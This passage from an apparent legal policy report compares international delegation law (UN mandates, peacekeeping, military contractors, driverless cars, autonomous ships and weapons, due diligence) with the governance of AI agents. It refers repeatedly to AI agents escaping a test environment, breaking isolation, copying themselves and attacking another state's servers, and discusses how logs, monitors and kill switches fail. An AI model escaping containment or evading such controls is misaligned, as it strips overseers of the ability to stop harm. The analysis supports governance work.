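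An expiry date therefore prevents one kind of abuse but allows another. Lobel and Ratner favour a compromise proposed by the legal scholar David Caron. The Council would write a special voting rule into a resolution so that no single permanent member could keep the resolution in force.

An expiry date also doesn't stop a delegate from exceeding its mandate before then. In 2011 the Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign continued until the government fell. Brandes and Zemach (2012) report that many international lawyers thought the intervention had grossly exceeded the mandate. They trace the problem to the Council's lack of control over how states carry out its authorisations, and link the resulting distrust to the Council's failure to act on Syria. Clearer mandates would help, but the legal scholar Byers defends deliberate ambiguity as a pragmatic choice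 when the alternative is an open split among Council members.

### Peacekeepers with two principals

The UN has no army, so states lend it soldiers. A UN commander directs their operations, while each government keeps the power to discipline and withdraw its own troops. If the soldiers cause harm, the UN and their government can each blame the other.

In Behrami (2007), the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether France or the UN was responsible for an explosion in Kosovo. Children had found unexploded cluster bomblets, and one went off, killing a boy and blinding his brother. The family blamed France, whose troops were in charge of the area as part of an international security force. The Court held the UN responsible because a UN mission was in charge of mine clearance and the Security Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" over the security force. The Court had no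 jurisdiction over the UN, so the family's claim failed.

The International Law Commission took a different approach in its 2011 articles on the responsibility of international organisations. When a state lends troops to an organisation but keeps some authority over them, the Commission asks whether the organisation had effective control over the specific conduct. The test has a different purpose here than in the Nicaragua case, because the soldiers are already an organ of either the state or the organisation, and the test is used only to determine which.

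In Al-Jedda, also in 2011, the European Court moved closer to this view. British forces had held a man in Basra for more than three years without charge, and Britain argued that the UN was responsible for the detention because the Security Council had authorised the multinational force in Iraq. The Court disagreed because the Council had neither effective control nor ultimate authority over the troops. It held Britain responsible for the detention, which violated the man's right to liberty.

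Dutch courts went further over Srebrenica, where Dutch soldiers served under UN command in July 1995. After the town fell, the soldiers made several Muslim men leave the Dutch compound, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. In 2013, the Dutch Supreme Court held the Netherlands responsible for three of these deaths because the government in The Hague had become closely involved in the evacuation, which gave it effective control over what the soldiers did. The court also accepted that the same conduct could be attributed to both the state and the UN, so the UN's role did not relieve the Netherlands of responsibility.

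In 2019 the court considered about 350 other men whom the soldiers had not allowed to stay in the compound. It estimated that they would have had a 10 per cent chance of surviving if they had stayed, and ordered the state to pay 10 per cent of their relatives' losses. The relatives could not recover the rest from the UN, which has immunity from national courts.

These cases suggest how to divide responsibility when one company runs another company's AI model. The developer keeps some power over the model, as a government does over troops it lends, while the customer directs the model's daily work. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while customers know the use but may not know the weaknesses. Under a rule like Behrami's, the victim could be left with a claim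 only against a company that no court can reach. The Dutch approach is better for the victim because it assigns responsibility based on who controlled the harmful conduct, and both companies can be held responsible.

### Military contractors and the Montreux Document

In September 2007, guards from Blackwater, an American company that protected US diplomats, killed 17 Iraqis in Nisour Square in Baghdad. A rule left over from the occupation shielded such contractors from Iraqi courts. American courts eventually convicted four of the guards, whom President Trump pardoned in 2020.

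Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross worked with governments on the use of contractors in war zones, and in 2008, 17 states agreed on the Montreux Document. It restates existing law and adds more than 70 recommended practices. It is soft law and creates no new obligations. Its main contribution is to separate the roles of the state that hires a contractor, the state where the contractor operates and the state where it is registered.

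The hiring state keeps its own obligations under the laws of war when it uses a contractor, and it may not outsource tasks that those laws reserve for officials, such as commanding a prisoner-of-war camp. It should check a company's record and training before signing, and write contracts it can end if the company misbehaves. The host state, where the contractor works, should license companies and supervise them as far as it can. The home state, where the company is registered or headquartered, should consider requiring a permit for services abroad. All three must investigate and prosecute certain serious crimes. A contract alone does not make the hiring state responsible for everything the company does, since a claimant must still meet tests like those in Articles 5 and 8.

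More than 50 states now support the document. It led to an industry code of conduct in 2010 and, three years later, to an association that certifies and monitors companies. Switzerland then passed a law that requires security companies based there to sign the code before they work abroad. The voluntary code thus became binding through national law and through contracts with customers who required it.

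The document depends on governments choosing to support it. Russia never endorsed it, and Russia's Wagner Group fought in Ukraine, Syria and several African countries. The document also gives victims no legal claim. For AI, its division of roles is probably more useful than its voluntary form. A ministry in one country may hire a developer from a second to run agents on servers in a third. Without assigned roles, each government could assume that another was supervising the work.

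### Limits on delegating through an organisation

A state might also try to escape a duty by having an international organisation do what the state itself may not. Under Article 61 of the Commission's 2011 articles, a member state is responsible if it takes advantage of an organisation's powers to get round one of its own obligations, by causing the organisation to do something that would have breached that obligation had the state done it. This holds even if the organisation has broken no rule that binds it.

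Suppose State A has promised not to attack foreign power grids, but persuades an alliance with its own legal personality to launch AI agents against State B's grid. Under Article 61, State A could not defend itself by saying that the alliance had made no such promise. But the Commission interprets "circumvents" as requiring an intention to avoid the obligation, so State A would not be responsible under Article 61 for a result it did not intend. The article is therefore better suited to deliberate evasion than to loss of control.

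European Union law limits in advance which powers an institution may delegate. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, let two private bodies run a subsidy scheme for scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steel company, challenged what it had to pay. In 1958 the Court of Justice ruled that an authority cannot delegate wider powers than it has. It may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, and it must be able to review their use strictly against objective criteria. Delegating broad discretion would also transfer responsibility to the body that receives it.

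The Court has since relaxed the rule but not abandoned it. In 2014 it let an EU financial agency keep its emergency power to ban short selling, a way of betting that a share price will fall, because the legislation set conditions for using the power and required consultation. A government could apply the same test to an AI agent. An agent that checks whether a benefit claim contains the required documents would pass. An agent told to "reduce fraud" and left to choose how would probably fail, because nobody could say in advance which decisions would exceed its powers.

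States can also tighten their control over a power after delegating it. *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance* (Daugirdas, 2026) describes a private board that writes accounting standards. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its standards, and critics objected that the board was not accountable enough. Public authorities responded by creating a state-controlled board to monitor it.

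### Tracing an AI agent's authority to a person

In 2024, the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for national legislatures, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts made by software. Under the model law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated action. If they have not, the action is treated as that of the person who uses the system to take it, and that person cannot disown it merely because the result was unexpected.

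The user of a system normally bears the risk that it will act in unintended ways, but Reed and colleagues point to an exception for cases in which the other party knew, or ought to have realised, that this was happening. If a company's purchasing agent orders 500 chairs when its manager wanted 50, the seller can normally hold the company to the order. If the agent offers a thousand times the market price, the seller should realise that something is wrong and cannot rely on the offer.

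The Model Law has no force until a legislature enacts it. It deals only with contracts, so it would not help State B, which has no contract with the company. It also depends on someone being able to identify the user, which may be difficult when agents from several companies work together.

Existing technical protocols can show that an AI agent exists and has permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person had the right to authorise its actions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes an independent registry that would tie each agent to at least one identified person or company. Machine-readable legal instruments would set out the agent's authority, and software would check each act against them as it happened. The responsible person could also withdraw that authority, which the paper calls a legal kill switch.

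Such a registry could save State B days of searching for someone to contact. But agents that have escaped from a test are unlikely to identify themselves, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of its limits. Registration would be most useful if banks, cloud providers and other businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents, because an escaped agent would then have fewer places to act.

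### Which controls work on an AI agent

Limits on scope carry over well to AI agents, and in one respect they can be stronger than in international organisations. A general can decide to exceed a mandate, but an AI agent without the password for a database cannot open it unless it finds another way in. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did find ways out of their isolation, so the strength of such a limit depends on the security that enforces it. Delegation between agents needs a limit too. Meroni's rule that nobody can delegate more power than they have could be enforced technically, so that an agent passing on a task can pass on no more access than it holds.

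Expiry dates are even easier to apply to AI. A company can issue passwords that expire after an hour, so that somebody has to act to keep an agent running. A government faces the same choice when it licenses a model. If the licence lasts until the regulator revokes it, the company benefits from delay, much as the United States and Britain did under Resolution 678. If the licence expires unless renewed, the company has to make its case again. However, an expiry date cannot retrieve data that an agent has already copied.

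Investigators could reconstruct the July attack because they had logs of the agents' messages and written reasoning, but Reed and colleagues warn that a model's account of its reasoning may not be true. A record of the files it opened and the payments it made is more reliable evidence, if the agent cannot alter it. Reed and colleagues also consider after-the-fact supervision ineffective for managing the risks of autonomous systems. An agent can do a great deal between two reports, so a log prevents harm only if a person or another program reads it in time to intervene.

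A principal can revoke an AI agent's powers as long as it controls the computers on which the agent runs. Revocation fails if the agent has copied itself elsewhere. The principal does not need the agent's consent, whereas a UN commander who wants to send a battalion home needs the cooperation of the battalion's government. A budget for computing time works in a similar way, because the agent has to stop when the time runs out.

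Selection is less reliable. A principal can test a model before giving it access, but thousands of agents may run on the same model and share any weakness the tests missed. When an army recruits a bad soldier, the other recruits do not usually have the same flaw.

The tools that depend on fear do not work on AI agents. Contractors can lose their licence or go to prison, and officials worry about their careers, but an AI agent has none of these things to lose. Developers can train a model to avoid certain conduct, but training shapes the delegate rather than deterring it, and it did not prevent the July attack.

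Sanctions therefore have to target people and companies. Governments are willing to impose them, as the US Department of Defense showed in 2026 when it designated the AI developer Anthropic a supply chain risk. Daugirdas cites this as evidence that states can still impose serious consequences on a leading AI company. But the department was objecting to limits that Anthropic had placed on the use of its AI, so the case isn't evidence that governments will punish companies for setting too few limits.

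In the hypothetical, the company holds the passwords, the logs and the off switch. State B can block the agents on its own servers but cannot recall them. Whether anyone in State A must recall them depends on what State A requires of its companies.

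## Rules on human control of cars, ships and weapons

An off switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time and has the authority to use it. The governments that wrote treaties on road traffic, shipping and war assumed that this person would be on the spot, as a driver, a ship's master or a soldier. Because of automation, governments have had to decide whether the person may work from somewhere else, watch several machines at once or not be involved at all. They have gone furthest with cars. In November 2026, they spent a week of talks on weapons arguing over whether to use the word "negotiate".

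### Cars without a driver in control

The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic sets common rules so that people can drive across borders. It requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, who must be able to control it at all times. Governments first adapted this rule to new technology through an amendment that took effect in 2016. The amendment still required a driver, but it accepted systems that influence the driving if they met international technical standards or if the driver could override them or switch them off.

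Article 34 bis, in force since 14 July 2022, removes that obstacle. It treats the requirement for a driver as satisfied while a vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with national technical rules, any applicable international ones, and national law on how such vehicles may operate. This is a legal fiction, because the article does not make the software a driver. Nor does it name anyone to take over the driver's duties. It also has effect only within each country's own borders, so a country that allows driverless taxis cannot oblige its neighbours to admit them.

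National law therefore decides who replaces the driver. Germany's 2021 law permits driverless vehicles in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" can deactivate them and approve manoeuvres remotely. The supervisor does not have to watch constantly. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself and makes a company responsible instead. The British government plans to bring the Act's main provisions into force in 2027.

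The treaty change mattered less in the United States and China, the largest markets for driverless taxis, because neither is a party to the Vienna Convention. The United States belongs to an older convention, from 1949, that also requires a driver, but it has let driverless taxis operate anyway.

### What the regulations ask of the human

Article 34 bis relies on separate technical rules, and the main international one is UN Regulation 157, which a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted in June 2020. It covers cars that keep themselves in lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. The forum first capped the speed at 60 kilometres per hour and later raised the limit to 130.

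While the automated driving system is on, it does all the driving, but the human must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. The car checks for signs that the human is available, such as blinking or head movements. When it approaches a situation it cannot handle, it signals the human to take over. If the human doesn't respond, the car may begin an emergency stop after ten seconds, with its hazard lights on. A recorder stores when the system was active and when it signaled for a takeover, so investigators can establish whether the human or the system was driving.

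The regulation gives the human a minimum amount of time to respond and assumes that the human may not respond. Developers of AI agents could easily copy this, because an agent that needs approval and receives none can usually pause, which is safer than stopping a car on a motorway.

The same forum planned to adopt much broader rules in 2026. In January its working party on automated vehicles approved two parallel drafts, to be voted on in June. One is a UN regulation for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries outside that system, such as the United States and China, can build into their own rules. Both drafts require the manufacturer to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars on the road and report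 problems. The drafts do not depend on a human ready to take over. Countries have six months to object to a new UN regulation, so the broader rules could not apply before 2027. In 2026, Regulation 157 was still the only UN regulation in force for cars that drive themselves.

### A ship's master on shore

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the state where a ship is registered, called the flag state, must ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of the ship. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, cannot rewrite that convention. Its code for autonomous ships therefore still requires a master but allows the master to be off the ship.

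In 2023 an IMO working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, however advanced its technology. The master may work on shore but must have the means to intervene. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment.

Other rules are harder to adapt. The regulations for preventing collisions at sea, for example, require a look-out "by sight and hearing", and lawyers can argue about whether cameras and microphones connected to an office on land are enough.

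The International Maritime Organization began reviewing its treaties for autonomous ships in 2017. In June 2025, its Maritime Safety Committee set a timetable under which a voluntary code for cargo ships was due in May 2026. Governments and shipowners would then gain experience with it. The committee would start developing a mandatory code in 2028, adopt it by July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032, about 15 years after the review began, using an amendment procedure that binds states unless they object.

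The requirement that only one master be responsible at a time would be useful when a developer, a customer and a cloud provider can each stop the same AI agent. A rule could require them to record who is in charge and when that changes. But a master on shore follows one ship or a few, and ships are slow. The IMO's answer would be much less convincing if the master had to follow a thousand ships.

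### Meaningful human control of weapons

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread after 2013, when the British campaign group Article 36 proposed it as a minimum standard for weapons. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but it roughly means that someone understands what a weapon is likely to do in its surroundings, has enough time and information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and can stop it.

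Human control is not "meaningful" if the person merely approves whatever the machine proposes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. In the British case, the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the crew in control of the battery had about a minute to decide whether the classification was correct.

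States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. In 2023 its parties asked a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group could draft ideas for a treaty but not negotiate one.

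The GGE on LAWS's provisional draft, *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention in those tasks. It still covers a weapon if a human set the type of target beforehand. The draft replaces "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the human's role vary with the weapon and the setting.

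The draft follows what diplomats call a two-tier approach, banning some weapons and regulating the rest. It prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cannot comply with the laws of war, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as those laws require. For other autonomous weapons, states should restrict the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing the parameters of its own mission without human intervention, and ensure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it can disable itself.

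The first tier adds less than it seems to, because using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already unlawful. The second tier is more useful and would carry over best to civilian AI. It limits in advance what the machine can do, so control does not depend entirely on somebody reacting quickly.

Even these modest provisions lost some of their force during 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, the chair explains that a whole paragraph was removed because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened existing obligations. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt with manufacturing among other things. Switzerland called what remained the minimum basis for going further. The group adopted its report by consensus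 the next day, its chair later told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026). In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that, in its view, the references to human judgement and control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control.

### Legal review before a weapon is used

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires each party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when a state studies or develops the weapon, earlier than most product approvals. The United States has not joined the protocol but conducts weapons reviews under its own policy.

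Each state reviews its own weapons, which is the system's weakness. States do not have to publish the results, no international body checks them, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. A review also covers a weapon only as it was at the time. A rifle stays much the same for decades, but a software update can change how an autonomous weapon chooses its targets. The experts' draft of December 2025 therefore calls on states to review any modification that significantly affects target selection or the weapon's expected effects.

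Governments could require a similar review of frontier models during development and after major updates. It would need a wider scope than Article 36, which covers whether a weapon's use would be lawful but not whether the laboratory can contain the weapon during tests. Reviewers who considered only lawful use could have approved OpenAI's models without examining the test environment from which the agents escaped in July.

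### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties had to decide in November 2026 what to do with the experts' work. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had called in 2023 for binding rules by 2026 and renewed the appeal in August, according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

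Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a draft protocol in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee suggested allowing until 2028, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and during the conference the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist, a legal news service.

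The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already covered these weapons. Either country could block a decision because the CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened on the last night. On Friday afternoon, the proposal was to negotiate a "framework protocol". This became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts. At around two in the morning, the text still provided for negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

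The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to write this instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward (quoted in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

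The group is now allowed to draft a whole instrument and not just elements of one, which is some progress. But getting this far took 13 years from the parties' first decision to discuss the subject, and the states that opposed a treaty can still veto one in 2028. Even if they agree, a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have accepted it, so binding rules before 2029 are very unlikely.

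Brazil's ambassador, quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now look outside the CCW. After CCW talks produced only weak limits on landmines, a group of governments negotiated a ban outside the CCW in 1997, and another group did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Both treaties have changed the behaviour of many armies, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could set a standard without binding the countries developing the most advanced weapons.

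### When a commander answers for subordinates

Existing law can hold an individual criminally responsible for crimes that others commit, which is separate from attributing a military AI system's conduct to a state. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a military commander is guilty of crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if three further conditions hold. First, the commander knew or should have known that the forces were committing or about to commit the crimes. Second, the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes or to report them for prosecution. Third, the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

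Effective control means something different here than in the Nicaragua case. It refers to a commander's practical ability to prevent or punish crimes, even if the commander did not direct the operation in which they occurred. Prosecutors face a harder test of knowledge for civilian superiors, such as ministers or company directors. They must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

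Jean-Pierre Bemba's case shows how distance can weaken this kind of responsibility. Bemba led a Congolese armed movement. In October 2002 he sent troops into the Central African Republic to help its president resist a coup. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged. Bemba stayed mostly in Congo but could reach their commanders by radio and satellite phone. In 2016 the trial judges convicted him under Article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

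In June 2018 the Appeals Chamber acquitted Bemba by three votes to two. The majority found that the conviction covered acts outside the charges and that the trial judges had misjudged what Bemba could have done. Bemba had set up inquiries and put some soldiers on trial. It said the trial judges had given too little weight to the difficulty of investigating crimes in a foreign country from a distance. A commander has to take the measures that are reasonable and possible at the time, not every measure a court can think of afterwards. The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction.

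The ruling is fair to commanders who are powerless, but it could also benefit those who deliberately limit their own power. A superior who stays away and has few means of investigating has fewer measures available to take. The "should have known" standard reduces this risk, because a military commander cannot rely on ignorance that results from failing to ask for reports.

### One supervisor and a thousand fast agents

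Article 28 of the Rome Statute would not apply to an employee who supervises AI agents in a company. It covers only the gravest international crimes and was written for human subordinates who can commit them. But its conditions are a good test of whether such a supervisor has any real control.

Suppose one employee is on duty while a thousand agents run overnight. The employee can stop all of them with a single command, which is more power than Bemba had over soldiers in another country. But the employee has to know when to stop them. A person spending ten seconds on each of the 70,000 messages and files from OpenAI's July test would need more than eight days without a break to read them all. An automatic monitor could pick out the suspicious ones, but then the employee's knowledge would depend on what the monitor flagged.

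The duty to prevent is also hard to meet, since agents can copy data before a human finishes reading the first alert. Punishing the agents does not deter them, so the remaining duty is to report the incident to people who can change the model or the test. A fair court following Bemba would probably excuse the employee for not doing what nobody in that position could have done.

The managers who decided to run a thousand agents under one person also chose the alerts and permissions, and they had weeks to think about these decisions. Any rule modelled on command responsibility should therefore apply to them first. It should also use the military standard of "should have known", because the more lenient civilian standard would protect managers who never asked how the supervision worked.

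### Why cars moved faster than weapons

The Vienna Convention already required a driver, so carmakers could not sell driverless cars in many countries until governments acted. By contrast, delay benefits a government that wants to develop autonomous weapons, because no treaty specifically bans them. The amendment for cars also relaxed a restriction and let each country keep its own restrictions, whereas a weapons protocol would impose new limits on armies.

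Countries gain from shared car standards because a manufacturer can sell the same model in many countries, and each country wants safe cars on its roads whatever others do. But an army that limits its own weapons may lose an advantage over a rival that does not. Engineers can also test whether a car stops in time, but they have no comparable test for whether an attack would cause excessive civilian harm. In addition, a single country can block a decision under the CCW, though not an amendment to the road convention.

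Transport law can also move slowly. The binding code for shipping will take about as long as the weapons talks have so far, even without comparable military rivalry. The law on cars moved quickly because manufacturers were ready to sell and the treaty was blocking them.

Frontier AI looks more like weapons in this respect. Companies can already train and run the models in most countries without new international rules, and their governments see an advantage in staying ahead. Cars would become a more relevant example if governments first required a licence or a responsible human for certain AI agents. Developers would then have a reason to help write the standards that let them deploy those agents.

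### Humans who only absorb blame

In March 2018 an Uber automated test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but did not recognise her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking during automated driving, and had recently cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at a phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

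The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside, and the human nearest to an automated system may likewise absorb the blame and protect the company that designed it. Vasquez was at fault for not watching the road, but people are bad at watching a machine when they rarely have to intervene, and Uber had relied on one person to do this for hours.

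Rules should still require a human. A named person gives the police or a foreign government someone to call, and can stop a machine when its designers have overlooked something. But this safeguard exists only in name if the law makes that person responsible without requiring that they be given the means to carry out that responsibility. Regulation 157 does better because it gives the driver a warning, a minimum time to react and a car that stops if the driver does not respond. The British law goes further by shifting criminal responsibility for the driving to a company while the system is engaged.

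In the hypothetical, the company in State A could name a night-shift employee as the human in control of its test. That would help State B very little if the employee had no useful alerts and needed a manager's permission to stop the agents. Unless State A makes rules about it, the company decides what alerts the employee gets and whether the employee can stop the agents without permission.

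## A state's duty to supervise private companies

State A may have broken the law even though the intrusion into State B's servers was not its own act. States owe one another due diligence, a duty to take all reasonable measures to prevent harm. This is an obligation of conduct, so the harm alone does not prove a breach. In *The Attribution of Omissions*, Schmid and Erceiş (2023) compared government papers on how international law applies to cyber operations. Some governments treat due diligence as an alternative to the ordinary rules of state responsibility, for cases where those rules would not hold a state responsible. Schmid and Erceiş find this unconvincing, because a state that fails to take the required measures has committed an omission of its own. Legislators who passed no law and officials who ignored a warning are organs of the state, so their omissions are easy to attribute to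 it. State B therefore doesn't have to prove that State A controlled the agents, but it must show what State A should have done and failed to do.

### From a shipyard to the climate

One of the first major cases arose during the American Civil War, when a private shipyard near Liverpool built a warship, the Alabama, for the Confederacy. The United States warned Britain, which was neutral, but the ship left in July 1862 while officials were still considering whether to detain it. It then captured dozens of Northern merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage that the Alabama and other ships had done. They held that a neutral state must take care in proportion to the risk to others if it fails. They also rejected Britain's defence that its own laws had given it too little power to act.

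*Due Diligence in International Law* (Ridings, 2025) describes how early tribunals derived the duty from sovereignty. They reasoned that because a state has authority over its territory, it must protect the rights of other states there. Arbitrators applied this idea to pollution in the Trail Smelter case, in which sulphur dioxide from a privately owned smelter in Canada was damaging crops and trees in the state of Washington. In 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state. It also limited the smelter's emissions. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, because Canada had agreed beforehand to compensate the United States.

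In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines that struck two British warships in Albanian waters. It held that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory. But a foreign victim can rarely collect evidence there, so the Court let Britain rely on indirect evidence. Albania had been watching the channel closely, and its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. Even if Albania had found out at the last moment, it could still have warned the approaching ships.

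In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina challenged Uruguay's decision to let a Finnish company build a pulp mill on a river the two countries share. The Court found that Uruguay had not informed the countries' river commission in time, as a treaty required, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The Court said that a state must have the environmental impact assessed before it allows a project that may cause significant harm across a border, and must monitor the project afterwards. The state must also enforce its rules against private operators. Argentina received a declaration that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations, and the mill stayed open.

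In 2001 the International Law Commission completed a set of articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, separate from its articles on state responsibility. Under the prevention articles, a state must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other states or at least to minimise the risk. It should require prior authorisation and a risk assessment, consult the states that might be harmed, prepare for emergencies and warn those states immediately if an emergency occurs. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often rely on them.

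The most recent major statement is the Court's advisory opinion on climate change of 23 July 2025. Advisory opinions aren't binding, but governments and courts take them seriously. According to Ridings, the Court described due diligence as a "stringent" standard that varies with a state's circumstances and over time. A state must take account of science, international standards and its own capabilities, and it can be responsible if it fails to limit the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. In *Interlinkages between human rights, climate action and due diligence obligations of states*, Subedi (2025) thinks the Court turned a relatively soft principle into a powerful standard. Ridings is more cautious and notes that the Court did not explain what a stringent standard requires beyond an ordinary one.

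### Knowledge, capacity and harm

A state can exercise due diligence only if it knows or should know about the risk. Actual knowledge is easiest to prove when the victim has sent a warning. In *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law*, Oyarzábal (2026), a member of the International Law Commission, wants the Commission to examine more closely what a state "ought to have known". He argues that the law has long expected governments to be vigilant in identifying risks, and that courts can expect states to know more as technology improves.

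The state must also be able to act. In Bosnia and Herzegovina's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice considered Serbia's influence over the Bosnian Serb forces. Serbia had to use that influence even if it could not have prevented the genocide alone, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded. A government that ignored a dangerous AI test therefore could not excuse itself by saying that the company might have disobeyed its orders.

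The harm must be foreseeable and, under the prevention articles, "significant", which the Commission interprets as more than detectable but not necessarily serious. A state must also consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so both a small chance of disaster and a large chance of moderate damage count. The state does not have to foresee exactly how an accident will happen.

The care required of a state rises with the danger, as it did for the Alabama. It also rises as knowledge improves, so a precaution that was adequate one year may be inadequate the next. Due diligence therefore suits AI unusually well, since a court can apply the same rule to a new model without waiting for governments to amend a treaty. But a government cannot be sure in advance how much care will be enough.

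It is less clear whether a state can breach the duty before anything has gone wrong. In the Bosnian case, the International Court of Justice held that a state violates its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. But in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Court recognised that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk of genocide, as Pavlopoulos (2026) explains in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*. If courts took the same view of AI, State B could complain about a reckless test before any agent escaped. That would be a large step, because the duty to prevent genocide comes from a treaty specific to genocide. A failure to assess a risk is easier to challenge before harm occurs, because the assessment itself is an obligation.

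### The International Law Commission's new project

The International Law Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in May 2025 and appointed Ridings, one of its members, to lead the work. The UN General Assembly took note of the decision that December, according to the Commission's *Due diligence in international law* (2026). Ridings's first report, dated 4 March 2026, reviews the material since the late nineteenth century and sets out the questions the Commission needs to answer.

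The main question is whether due diligence is an obligation in its own right or a standard for judging whether a state has met some other obligation. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) reports that scholars have moved towards the second view over the past few decades. If due diligence is an obligation in its own right, State B can rely directly on the principle from the Corfu Channel case that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Otherwise, State B must first find a specific duty to prevent this kind of harm, and no treaty in force creates one for AI agents.

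Oyarzábal warns against treating environmental law as a template for every field. Environmental cases supply most of the detailed practice, but some of their rules may not fit elsewhere. He also notes that the International Law Association, a scholarly body, gave up a similar study because it found no workable method for comparing fields. In the *ILA Study Group on Due Diligence in International Law First Report*, French and Stephens (2014) had set out to establish whether different branches of the law share a common understanding of due diligence.

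The Commission usually takes years to finish a topic, and Ridings has not yet proposed any rules. Governments that want an agreed list of duties for AI soon will have to write it themselves. Several older treaties could serve as models because they name a particular state to supervise a private company.

### Satellites and continuing supervision

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 resolved a dispute between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow companies as well. Under Article VI, companies may operate in space, but states bear international responsibility for their national activities, whether a government agency or a company carries them out. The "appropriate" state must authorise a company's activities and supervise them continuously.

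Most lawyers read this as a major exception to the normal rules of attribution. If a private satellite operator does something the treaty forbids, its state is responsible even if the state did not direct the operator and, on the usual reading, even if the state was not careless. A separate treaty covers compensation for damage.

Governments carry out Article VI through national licences. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission refused to license four tiny satellites built by Swarm Technologies, an American start-up, because it feared they would be too small to track reliably. Swarm launched them anyway in January 2018, on an Indian rocket. The commission fined the company $900,000 and made it accept closer oversight. It could enforce the penalty because the company and its business were in the United States, even though the launch took place abroad, but by then the satellites were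 already in orbit.

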